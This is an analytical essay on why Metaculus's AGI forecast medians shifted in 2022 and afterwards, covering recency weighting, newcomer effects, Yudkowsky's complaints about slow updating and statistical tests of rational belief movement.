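Later models are much better at unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when its software preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, partly because it wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own.

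The ARC-AGI-3 result does not settle whether AI can meet the Atari criterion, because players of ARC-AGI-3 can take their time over each move, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. But the game was so difficult for earlier programs because it required exploring an unfamiliar world efficiently, and GPT-6 Astra does that better than most people. A well-funded laboratory could probably meet the criterion now if it wanted to.

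### Easy tests that nobody runs

In mid-2026 Metaculus still listed both questions as open. The median for the weak question was 3 September 2027, with a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, it had been October 2027. AI improved greatly over the next three and a half years, but the median ended about a month earlier, after falling to January 2026 and rising again. January 2026 passed without a resolution.

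The strong median, by contrast, kept falling. It was 2040 in October 2022, June 2033 in October 2025 and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, September 2032 in March 2026. By mid-2026 it was November 2030. If people had been answering both questions from a general feeling about AGI, the two medians should have moved together. The weak median did not fall further, which suggests that many later forecasters had read the criteria and thought about who would bother to satisfy them. This is weaker evidence about spring 2022, when the question had fewer than a third as many forecasters.

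The strong question is also less likely to stay unresolved, because it can resolve without anyone running the tests. Its MMLU criterion has become easier because it no longer sets a minimum score for each subject, and OpenAI's o1 model reached the required average in 2024. The model car is still a real obstacle because the system has to control a robot.

A test can thus be too easy to show general intelligence and still delay a question's resolution for years. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a good research problem in 2018, when programs could not explore it efficiently. By 2026 a success would impress few people and would not help sell a product, so a laboratory has little reason to spend a week on it. Carey objected that the weak question might resolve before general intelligence arrived. It could also stay open after systems become far more capable than its writers imagined in 2020, because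 nobody has run the right test. In either case, the resolution date is a poor guide to when general intelligence will arrive.

### A definition based on work

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to define AGI by the work it can do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey of its panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The survey question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

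This addresses Carey's complaint fairly directly, except that it leaves out physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume it happens this century, so they are not comparable with Metaculus's medians. An expert who held all the median views would give a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (three quarters of 80%). That expert's overall median would be around 2057, about 27 years later than the strong question's median in the same year.

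Much of that difference probably comes from the definition. Averaging 90% on a multiple-choice test is far easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price. But the panel may also have expected slower progress than Metaculus forecasters did. It predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a human expert three to four hours. The evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

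Defining AGI by work also leaves some ambiguity. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes the same question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best people at nearly all non-physical work. Beating the best person at a task is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, and the footnote mentions neither the cost limit nor the requirement to cover every occupation.

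## The view that attention and imitation moved the median

The arguments about PaLM, Gato and the resolution criteria all depend on the assumption that forecasters moved their dates because of what the new models could do. Scott Alexander was not sure of this when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten on 18 April 2022, just after the weak question's median had dropped to 2033. He wrote that DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla did not seem to be bigger steps than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, OpenAI's first program for drawing pictures from descriptions. He could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. Yet the expected wait for weakly general AI had shrunk from about 20 years to about 10.

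This is odd, because if four earlier results had each halved the wait, the wait before the first of them would have been about 320 years. Few people in 2012 can have thought that a machine would need until the 24th century to do well on the SAT. Either forecasters had reacted too little to the earlier results, or they were reacting too much to the new ones, or the new models were special in some way that Alexander had missed. He allowed for the last possibility, since he was not an expert.

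The question's history makes the spring 2022 shift slightly less puzzling. Its median had already fallen by 18 years around GPT-3's release, so forecasters may have reacted at least as strongly to that model. But the median then drifted back by 15 years before falling again, and these movements don't obviously track evidence, so Alexander's suspicion remains.

### A panic on LessWrong

Alexander's alternative explanation was that alarm had spread among the forecasters. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published a post titled "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy" on 1 April. Yudkowsky had spent his career trying to prevent AI from destroying humanity, and now expected that it would probably kill everyone fairly soon. Alexander, who was somewhat panicky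 himself, thought that the post contained little new about dates, but that its emotional framing had affected readers much more than earlier versions of the same opinion.

He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. In a cascade, the same evidence gets counted many times. Suppose one careful reader's opinion that AI is near should raise the odds that it is by a factor of 1.5. If ten readers reach that opinion independently, the odds should rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one reader reaches it and nine others adopt it on trust, the odds should still rise by a factor of only 1.5. On Metaculus, the ten forecasts would look the same in both cases.

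Alexander cited one precedent, a LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how abruptly AI would overtake humans, which had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. This shows that some forecasters followed LessWrong, but the effect was small, and they may have been persuaded by the arguments rather than imitating anyone.

The dates are too close together to distinguish the effect of Yudkowsky's post from that of the models. The post appeared three days before PaLM and five days before DALL-E 2, and the first recorded drop in the median, from 2043 to 2039, covers the whole week.

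Imitation could have moved the date earlier only if people copied something other than the current community median, such as the mood on LessWrong, or extrapolated from the direction in which the median was already moving. A newcomer who copied the median itself would have left it where it was. Metaculus hides the community's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that early predictions don't bias later ones, but the weak question had been open for more than two years and anyone could see its median.

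*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* reports little evidence of herding among Metaculus users, and none that herding grew with the number of forecasters. Users did tend to predict the existing median, even after the analyst allowed for their fondness for multiples of five. A habit like that would have slowed the median's fall in April 2022. The analysis was not about AI questions or weeks of unusual excitement, so it is weak evidence on whether people were copying opinions from LessWrong.

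### New opinions or new people

In the discussion under Leong's post on 12 April, Basil Halperin raised the possibility that the median may have moved because people who already expected AI soon had only now made a forecast, rather than because existing forecasters had moved their dates earlier. This would be a composition effect, in which a group's median changes because different people take part.

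Halperin considered both informative, and thought they would be equally informative in a real-money prediction market. Traders there have to risk money to move the price, and anyone who disagrees can profit by betting the other way. On Metaculus, a newcomer gains influence just by submitting a forecast. An earlier forecaster who still expects AGI in 2045 has to reaffirm that forecast, or their influence shrinks.

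As a crude measure, Halperin noted that the number of forecasters on the question had risen 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. Another commenter, AllAmericanBreakfast, said that about 60 of them had arrived in the last few days. If the LessWrong comment that counted 298 forecasters was about the weak question, only about 14 people joined between mid-March and roughly 8–10 April, and about 56 more joined by 12 April.

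AllAmericanBreakfast suspected that the papers, the panic on LessWrong and publicity from Alexander's blog had drawn a lot of attention to the question. AllAmericanBreakfast was unsure whether the newcomers were updating thoughtfully or following the crowd, because no money was at stake, the resolution date was distant, and people might want to signal loyalty to their group on this topic.

The timing of the newcomers' arrival makes it somewhat harder to attribute the shift entirely to a change in who was forecasting. The median had already dropped by four years when at most 14 newcomers had joined. They could have caused that drop only because Metaculus did not weight all forecasts equally.

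### How much weight the newest forecasts had

Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's most recent prediction and numbers these from oldest to newest. The n-th forecast then gets the weight

w(n) ∝ e^√n

Metaculus already used this rule in 2021. On a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a date question, the site combines the weighted curves into one and takes its median.

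With 354 forecasts, the newest one has about seven times the weight of the 71st newest and about 250 times the weight of the one in the middle. To find the share of the newest k forecasts, divide the sum of their weights by the sum of all 354:

| Newest forecasts | Share of forecasters | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% |
| 25 | 7% | 51% |
| 70 | 20% | 87% |
| 140 | 40% | 99% |

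The newest 70 forecasts, from a fifth of the participants, carried about 87% of the weight and could practically set the median. Even the newest 25 could outweigh the other 329. By the √n rule of thumb, about 19 new or updated forecasts would change the result substantially, and the newest 19 had about 42% of the weight.

An invented example shows how this could produce the drop without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that the 284 established forecasters have a combined median in the early 2040s and give a 36% chance that the system arrives before 2036. Seventy newcomers join and give that a 52% chance. The community's figure is then

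0.87 × 0.52 + 0.13 × 0.36 ≈ 0.50

so the median falls to 2036, as it did on 12 April. If every forecast had counted equally, the figure would have been only 39%, and the median would have stayed well after 2036.

The same rule can account for the sudden movements after Alexander's article. On 20 April, the community's median was 2032 and the middle half of its distribution ran from 2026 to 2044, so about 4% of the probability fell in each year shortly before the median. One new forecast with 2.8% of the weight, and all its probability before 2032, would have raised the chance of arrival by 2032 from 50% to 51.4% and moved the median about four months earlier. Two or three such forecasts could have caused the move of about nine months that New Savanna recorded between the afternoon of 19 April and early the next morning.

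### Old forecasters who came back

Some of the newest 70 forecasts may have come from established forecasters rather than the 70 newcomers, because revising or reaffirming a prediction also moves it to the front of the order. If newcomers' forecasts had alternated with updates from established forecasters, the newcomers would have had about half of the weight instead of 87%.

Revisions were common on this question. By June, 497 people had made 1,540 predictions, about three each, so more than a thousand were updates. Because no one has published how many of those updates came in April, the calculation with 70 newcomers shows only the effect they could have had on the median.

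Whoever the newest forecasters were, at least 87% of the weight in the median on 12 April belonged to forecasts less than about a month old. All 70 newcomers had forecast within the previous month, and any returning forecasters would only add to the number of recent predictions. By June, another 143 people had joined, and those who had last forecast before mid-March together held at most 0.3% of the weight.

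So the June median came almost entirely from people who had visited the question that spring, and they probably weren't a random sample of everyone who had ever forecast on it. People who read about PaLM and thought it changed everything had more reason to log in and move their date than people who read the same paper and weren't impressed. Metaculus gave the old forecasts of those who stayed away less weight with each new forecast. This could have moved the median even if no newcomers had joined.

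Site traffic matters so much because a forecast loses weight according to how many others come after it, not how old it is, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. In a quiet period, a prediction can remain among the most heavily weighted for months. In April 2022, 56 more people joined within a few days, and the forecast that had been the newest of 298 fell to about a fifth of the weight of the latest one.

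### Why newcomers may have been right

The rule has a sensible purpose, since old forecasts go stale. A prediction from February 2020 predates GPT-3, and a median that gave it full weight would be slow to reflect later events. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared ways of combining forecasts on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The recency-weighted median had a Brier score of 0.121, and the unweighted median 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

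Newcomers also seem to improve the community forecast. When the Metaculus employee removed the 5 to 30 forecasters with the lowest reputation scores from each question, the community forecast got slightly worse. New users start with a score a little below zero, so most of those removed may have been newcomers. Newcomers may help because they know things the regulars don't, even if their individual forecasts are worse.

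Both results come from yes-or-no questions, most of which must have resolved within a few years. The latest forecasters on such questions often know more because they have seen more of the relevant events before the deadline. Someone who forecast a system for the 2030s in April 2022 had no such advantage over someone who did so in March, apart from the new papers. The results make it wrong to dismiss the newcomers, but they don't show that the newcomers were right about AI.

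At least one established forecaster, David Johnston, gave reasons for changing his forecast. His eight-year revision after Gato was neither a composition effect nor simple imitation, but we can't generalize from one person's account to the other 496 forecasters.

The later part of the fall is harder to attribute to mood, because Gato was directly relevant to the unified-system clause. The median dropped by about three years over the two months that included Gato's announcement. Alexander's hypothesis concerned the April drop, and he wrote before Gato existed. But attention was still growing, with 143 additional forecasters, so a change in who was forecasting could have contributed here as well.

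In early July, the site's top forecasters gave a date only about a year later than the whole community's, if the question about them referred to weakly general AI. In that case, newcomers cannot fully explain a median around 2030, because people with good track records had come to expect a similar date. But those forecasters could have been swayed by the same posts or by the community median, so their agreement is better evidence against a composition effect than against a cascade.

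The weak question's median stayed near 2028 for the rest of 2022. This is only limited evidence against a panic, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts. If few people had forecast after the excitement ended, the excited forecasts would have kept the most weight. The strong question's apparent rebound between July and September is roughly what one would expect if calmer forecasts had diluted a burst of early dates, but its records are too thin to say more.

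### Data that could settle it

To measure the composition effect, someone would need every forecast on the weak question from about March to June 2022, with its date, its full probability curve and an anonymous code for the person who made it. Let F₀(t) be the probability that the established forecasters gave to arrival by date t before the fall, F₁(t) what the same people gave afterwards, and G(t) what the newcomers gave. If the newcomers have a share s of the weight, the community's probability changes by

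(1 − s)(F₁ − F₀) + s(G − F₀)

The first term is the established forecasters' contribution and the second is the newcomers'. An analyst would also have to compare each returning forecaster's new prediction with their previous one. Otherwise F₁ could differ from F₀ merely because the returning forecasters had always expected AI earlier than those who stayed away.

Even this would not show whether forecasters were imitating each other. Two hundred of them might move together because they had all read the PaLM paper or because they had all read Yudkowsky. Many forecasts within hours of a popular post would be weak evidence of imitation. The forecasters' written reasons would be more helpful, but Metaculus doesn't require any.

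The data needed to study Alexander's puzzle exist. In December 2022, Metaculus' *The Million Predictions Hackathon* announced a contest to analyse the site's first million predictions, which covered more than 7,000 questions. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* describes the contest as the first time the site had opened its complete dataset for analysis, and the contest accepted 30 applications. The winners mostly worked on better ways to combine forecasts or spot good forecasters. One team displayed changes in the community forecast alongside news events, which is close to what is needed to resolve the puzzle, but the summary does not mention the AGI questions or any comparison of old and new forecasters.

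Another winning project, by Vasily Artyukhov, provides indirect evidence about bursts of attention. It tested extremizing, which means pushing the community forecast towards 0% or 100%, and varied the size of the push according to how closely the individual forecasts clustered in time. Pushing harder when they were highly clustered helped somewhat. The usual reason for extremizing is that forecasters have different pieces of evidence, each of which moves them only part of the way. If bursts of forecasts consisted mainly of people copying each other, pushing harder should not have helped. The effect was small, though, and a burst on an election question is probably different from one on AGI.

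The public interface that Metaculus (2023) launched in February 2023 offers aggregate forecasts, which outside researchers can't use to separate old forecasters from new ones. But niplav, who maintains a library for comparing forecasting datasets, notes that researchers can request private Metaculus data. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the spring 2022 forecasts by individual, so Halperin's question from 12 April 2022 remains unanswered.

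## The view that the forecasters should have moved earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the forecasters who moved the median in April 2022 had done so years too late. In his view, nobody should have needed PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla to expect AI that soon. Scott Alexander, by contrast, had doubted that these results were impressive enough to justify such a large revision.

Jotto999 quotes the two public remarks in which Yudkowsky argued that the forecasters should have moved earlier. On 18 April, Yudkowsky described what life is like for a slightly better Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. This person watches others move slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" towards views he reached six years before them, while his own beliefs follow a random walk that nobody can predict. Yudkowsky wondered whether Metaculus would be saner if its forecasters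 predicted what its forecast would be in three years. DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May. The news did not change Yudkowsky's own view, and that day he marvelled at the "strange inputs" other people needed to reach conclusions they could have reached with no input at all.

Yudkowsky later explained in a comment under Jotto999's post that his April remark responded to a shortening of about five years and implied that Metaculus would move again within three years. When it moved by as much again within a month, he counted this as a successful prediction, "if something of a meta one". The surviving figures fit his account only loosely, since the weak median fell by about three more years after April and the strong median by somewhere between five and ten.

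Zack Davis, another participant, suggested that the six years began in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In his reading, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, really worked, while the Metaculus forecasters needed to see DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato in 2022 before they agreed.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined published components, but David Johnston had been unsure whether anyone would combine them. Suppose two people both put the chance of weakly general AI by 2035 at 50% if a laboratory soon combines language with game playing, and at 30% if none does. One thinks the combination is 20% likely, so she starts at 34%. The other thinks it is 70% likely, so he starts at 44%. Gato's release moves both to 50%, a rise of 16 points for her and 6 for him,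 so the person who thought the combination likely still has to update. To keep his forecast unchanged, Yudkowsky must have been almost certain that something like Gato was coming, or have thought that it made no difference to the date.

### No published forecast to compare

Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says that trouble is coming, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. A track record needs forecasts that are recorded beforehand, clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had no such record for AI dates. niplav looked for even a partial record and found two bets Yudkowsky had lost, none he had won, and a Metaculus profile with no resolved predictions. Jotto999 wrote that if Yudkowsky thought the community's distribution was wrong, he could submit a better one.

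Yudkowsky had explained earlier why he would not give a forecast. He thought that naming particular years was harmful, that his stated probabilities might be "stupider" than his intuitions, and that dates for AGI were bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour suggested a median "well before 2050". Adam Shimi defended him, arguing that the evidence may be too thin for an honest forecaster to extract a precise distribution. Jotto999 replied that someone who is very uncertain should give a wide distribution rather than none.

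Rob Bensinger thought Yudkowsky still deserved a little credit for writing "well before 2050", since the strong median was probably about 2052 at the time and later moved in his direction. This seems fair, but it is very little credit, because a median of 2040 would also count as well before 2050. That would have been much closer than 2052 to where Metaculus went, but no earlier than the date Metaculus had reached by late May. If 2040 was Yudkowsky's median, he had no reason to think the forecasters' date was still too late.

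Yudkowsky also claimed to have come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the world. In Yudkowsky's favour, Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models used ordinary writing first. Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been right to expect more from AI, and to expect it from general methods. But Yudkowsky had also imagined a very small team taking over the world, whereas AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Davis pointed out that judging years later whose view better fits what happened is subjective.

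Yudkowsky made one bet with Christiano that anyone could check, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour because he had given it twice the probability, but both men had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had warned that the result would be mostly noise.

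Kokotajlo was more modest. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but he claimed no track record and considered it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median dates for AGI from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, going back as far as 2018. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

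### Was the next move easy to foresee?

Eli Tyre objected to how Yudkowsky scored his own April remark. The remark was a question, so if the Metaculus forecast had not moved again, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking. More likely, everyone would have forgotten it. People remember a remark like this only when it turns out well, so it is weak evidence of foresight even if its author sincerely meant it as a prediction.

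The commenter artifex accepted for the sake of argument that it was a prediction, but replied that it was too easy because most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year shortening at some point within three years. Artifex gave a high chance to both a five-year shortening and a five-year lengthening, and the strong median later swung that far in both directions.

The two forecasts are compatible because a date that moves a lot will probably be earlier than its starting point at some times and later at others. Suppose a median moves two years earlier or later each month, at random. Over three years, it has about a 60% chance of reaching a date at least five years earlier than where it started, and the same chance of reaching one at least five years later. The weak question's median had already swung widely in both directions before spring 2022, so anyone could see that it was volatile.

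Yudkowsky asked where the forecast would be after three years, not whether it would reach some value along the way. The weak median was 2033 on 18 April 2022 and October 2027 in February 2025, according to a stored copy of Anthony's question, so it was more than five years earlier. But most of that fall happened by June 2022, and the date has moved in both directions since. Earlier in 2026 it was June 2028, before it fell back to September 2027. The strong median supports Yudkowsky's argument better, because it has fallen by about seven years since June 2022, although it first rose by several.

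artifex did not claim that the forecasters were good Bayesians. The AGI medians contradicted each other and sometimes moved in ways that anyone could predict, and the forecasters knew it. They were nearly all unpaid, with thousands of questions to keep up to date, and only 601 of them had earned even 1,000 points, which an active user could do quite quickly. Finding a mistake in their work therefore did not show that the finder was a better forecaster. To show that, artifex suggested winning one of the site's tournaments.

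### What a sound forecaster may expect

Yudkowsky was relying on a real rule of probability. If p is today's probability of some event and q is the probability that the same person will give tomorrow, then

p = E[q]

where E means the average over everything that person might learn, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, already has a reason to be more confident today.

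The rule applies to the average and leaves the likely direction free. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. Over the next year there is an 80% chance that nothing much happens and the forecast slips to 35%, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough that lifts it to 60%. The average is

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 40%

so the forecast is sound, even though it will probably fall. An observer who bet on a fall would be right four times out of five, winning 5 points each time, and would lose 20 points on the fifth. A random walk with even odds of a step either way is a stricter requirement than the rule imposes.

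This pattern of slow slippage and sudden jumps is natural for a forecast with a deadline. Each quiet month leaves less time for the event to happen, which lowers its probability, and a breakthrough raises it. The pattern somewhat resembles the history of the weak question, in which the date crept later through 2021 and then fell sharply, but the resemblance is limited. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a year without AGI moves the median date only one year later, and the weak median had moved by 15 years in 14 months.

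The rule also doesn't apply to the median date, which is what everyone was watching. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2060, and expects to learn next year which it will be. The median is 2060 today, and next year it will either stay there or fall to 2030. An onlooker could be certain that the median won't move later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The forecaster's probability of arrival by 2035 does follow the rule. It is 40% now, and next year it has a 40% chance of becoming 100% and a 60% chance of becoming 0%, which averages 40%.

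So the fact that a median was likely to fall, and then fell, is not evidence of an error. Yudkowsky would need to show that the forecasters' probability for some fixed date was too low on average, given what they knew, and the history of the medians doesn't show this.

### Lewis on predictable updating

Gregory Lewis made the general argument in a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, with Yudkowsky's April remark as one of his targets. His example had no deadline effect. In January 2022 someone might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of evidence will probably favour him too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, being more surprising, might lower it to 54%. For the forecast to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. So when a forecaster is right about the favourite,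 the forecast will often rise in small steps and look sluggish in hindsight.

Lewis also explained how the crowd can repeatedly move towards someone's view even though that person is the worse forecaster. Suppose the crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions and is well calibrated, so nine of the events happen. A bolder forecaster gives 99% on all ten. On nine of the questions the crowd moves up towards the bold forecast, and the bold forecaster feels vindicated. But the crowd's Brier score is 0.090 and the bold forecaster's is 0.098, which is worse, because the bold forecaster's larger error on the one miss outweighs the smaller errors on the other nine. Without written probabilities, nobody could tell this person from someone with real foresight. Yudkowsky's position in May 2022 was much like this, except that none of the questions had resolved.

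Alexander had also been suspicious of forecasts that keep moving in one direction, but in June he conceded that he had been wrong. He pointed his readers to an analysis of whether Metaculus is slow to update, and summarized its conclusion as "probably no".

One commenter under Lewis's essay thought this was too lenient on the forecasters. Forecasters often update too slowly, and those who do produce predictable trends more often than sound forecasters. The commenter guessed about twice as often, but admitted that the figure was made up. On that guess, someone who started with even odds that Metaculus was slow to update should move to two to one after seeing such a trend. This reasoning seems right given those starting odds, but Lewis expected weaker forecasters to err mostly in the other direction, through overconfidence and overreaction to the latest news, which would lower the starting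 odds.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to test forecasts without knowing what evidence the forecasters had. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. The movement in one step from p to q is (q − p)². The uncertainty at p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Subtracting the uncertainty removed from the movement leaves

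(2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q averages p for a sound forecaster, this averages zero, so movement and uncertainty removed must be equal on average. The forecast that starts at 40% passes:

| | Slips to 35% | Jumps to 60% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 80% | 20% | |
| Movement | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| Uncertainty removed | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 |

The test needs many forecasts because a forecast's movement equals the uncertainty it removes only when averaged over both outcomes. A forecast that slips moves less than the uncertainty it removes, and one that jumps moves more.

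Forecasts show less movement than uncertainty removed when people react too little to evidence, as Yudkowsky thought the Metaculus forecasters had, and more when people react too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined over three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% too much movement. Those forecasters tended to change their minds too much, which fits Lewis's guess better than Yudkowsky's complaint.

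A single sequence of forecasts can fail this test by moving too much. Starting from 50%, a sound forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single sequence can fail by moving too little. For example, a politician might be certain to lose an election after any gaffe and to win without one, with an even chance of each. If no gaffe comes, a sound forecast climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. Fifty steps of one point each add up to a movement of 0.005, a fiftieth of the 0.25 of uncertainty removed. The forecaster looks very slow but has made no mistake. Yudkowsky accuses the forecasters of moving too slowly, so one AGI question could not prove him right even after it resolved.

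It is also unclear which probability to test. When the weak median fell from 2043 to 2036, the chance of arrival by 2036 rose to 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, this is too much movement, a sign of overreaction. The chance of arrival by 2050 was already above 50% and presumably rose further, which reduced uncertainty and counts as too little movement, a sign of underreaction. The same revision can therefore look like either, depending on the date one picks. The medians alone can't settle the question. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for a sound forecaster whose uncertainty is unknown. A median can swing even more easily when a forecaster is torn between an early date and a late one.

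In March 2023 an analyst applied these measures to the second half of each question's life for 5,335 Metaculus questions, and could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters updated soundly. Average movement was 0.0238 and average uncertainty removed was 0.0191. In the site's artificial intelligence category, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144. Movement exceeded the uncertainty removed in both cases, which suggests that forecasts moved too much rather than too little. This is weak evidence because the sample mixed probabilities with forecasts of dates and quantities, for which the two measures need not be equal even when updating is sound.

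Metaculus's record on AI gives more support to Yudkowsky's low opinion of the forecasters. In March 2023 the community's average Brier score was 0.126 across all resolved yes-or-no questions, but 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The reputation-weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category. The community was evidently poor at forecasting AI, and some of its members were a good deal better. But a Brier score is equally bad whether people expected progress too late or too early, so it doesn't show that the forecasters should have moved their AGI dates sooner.
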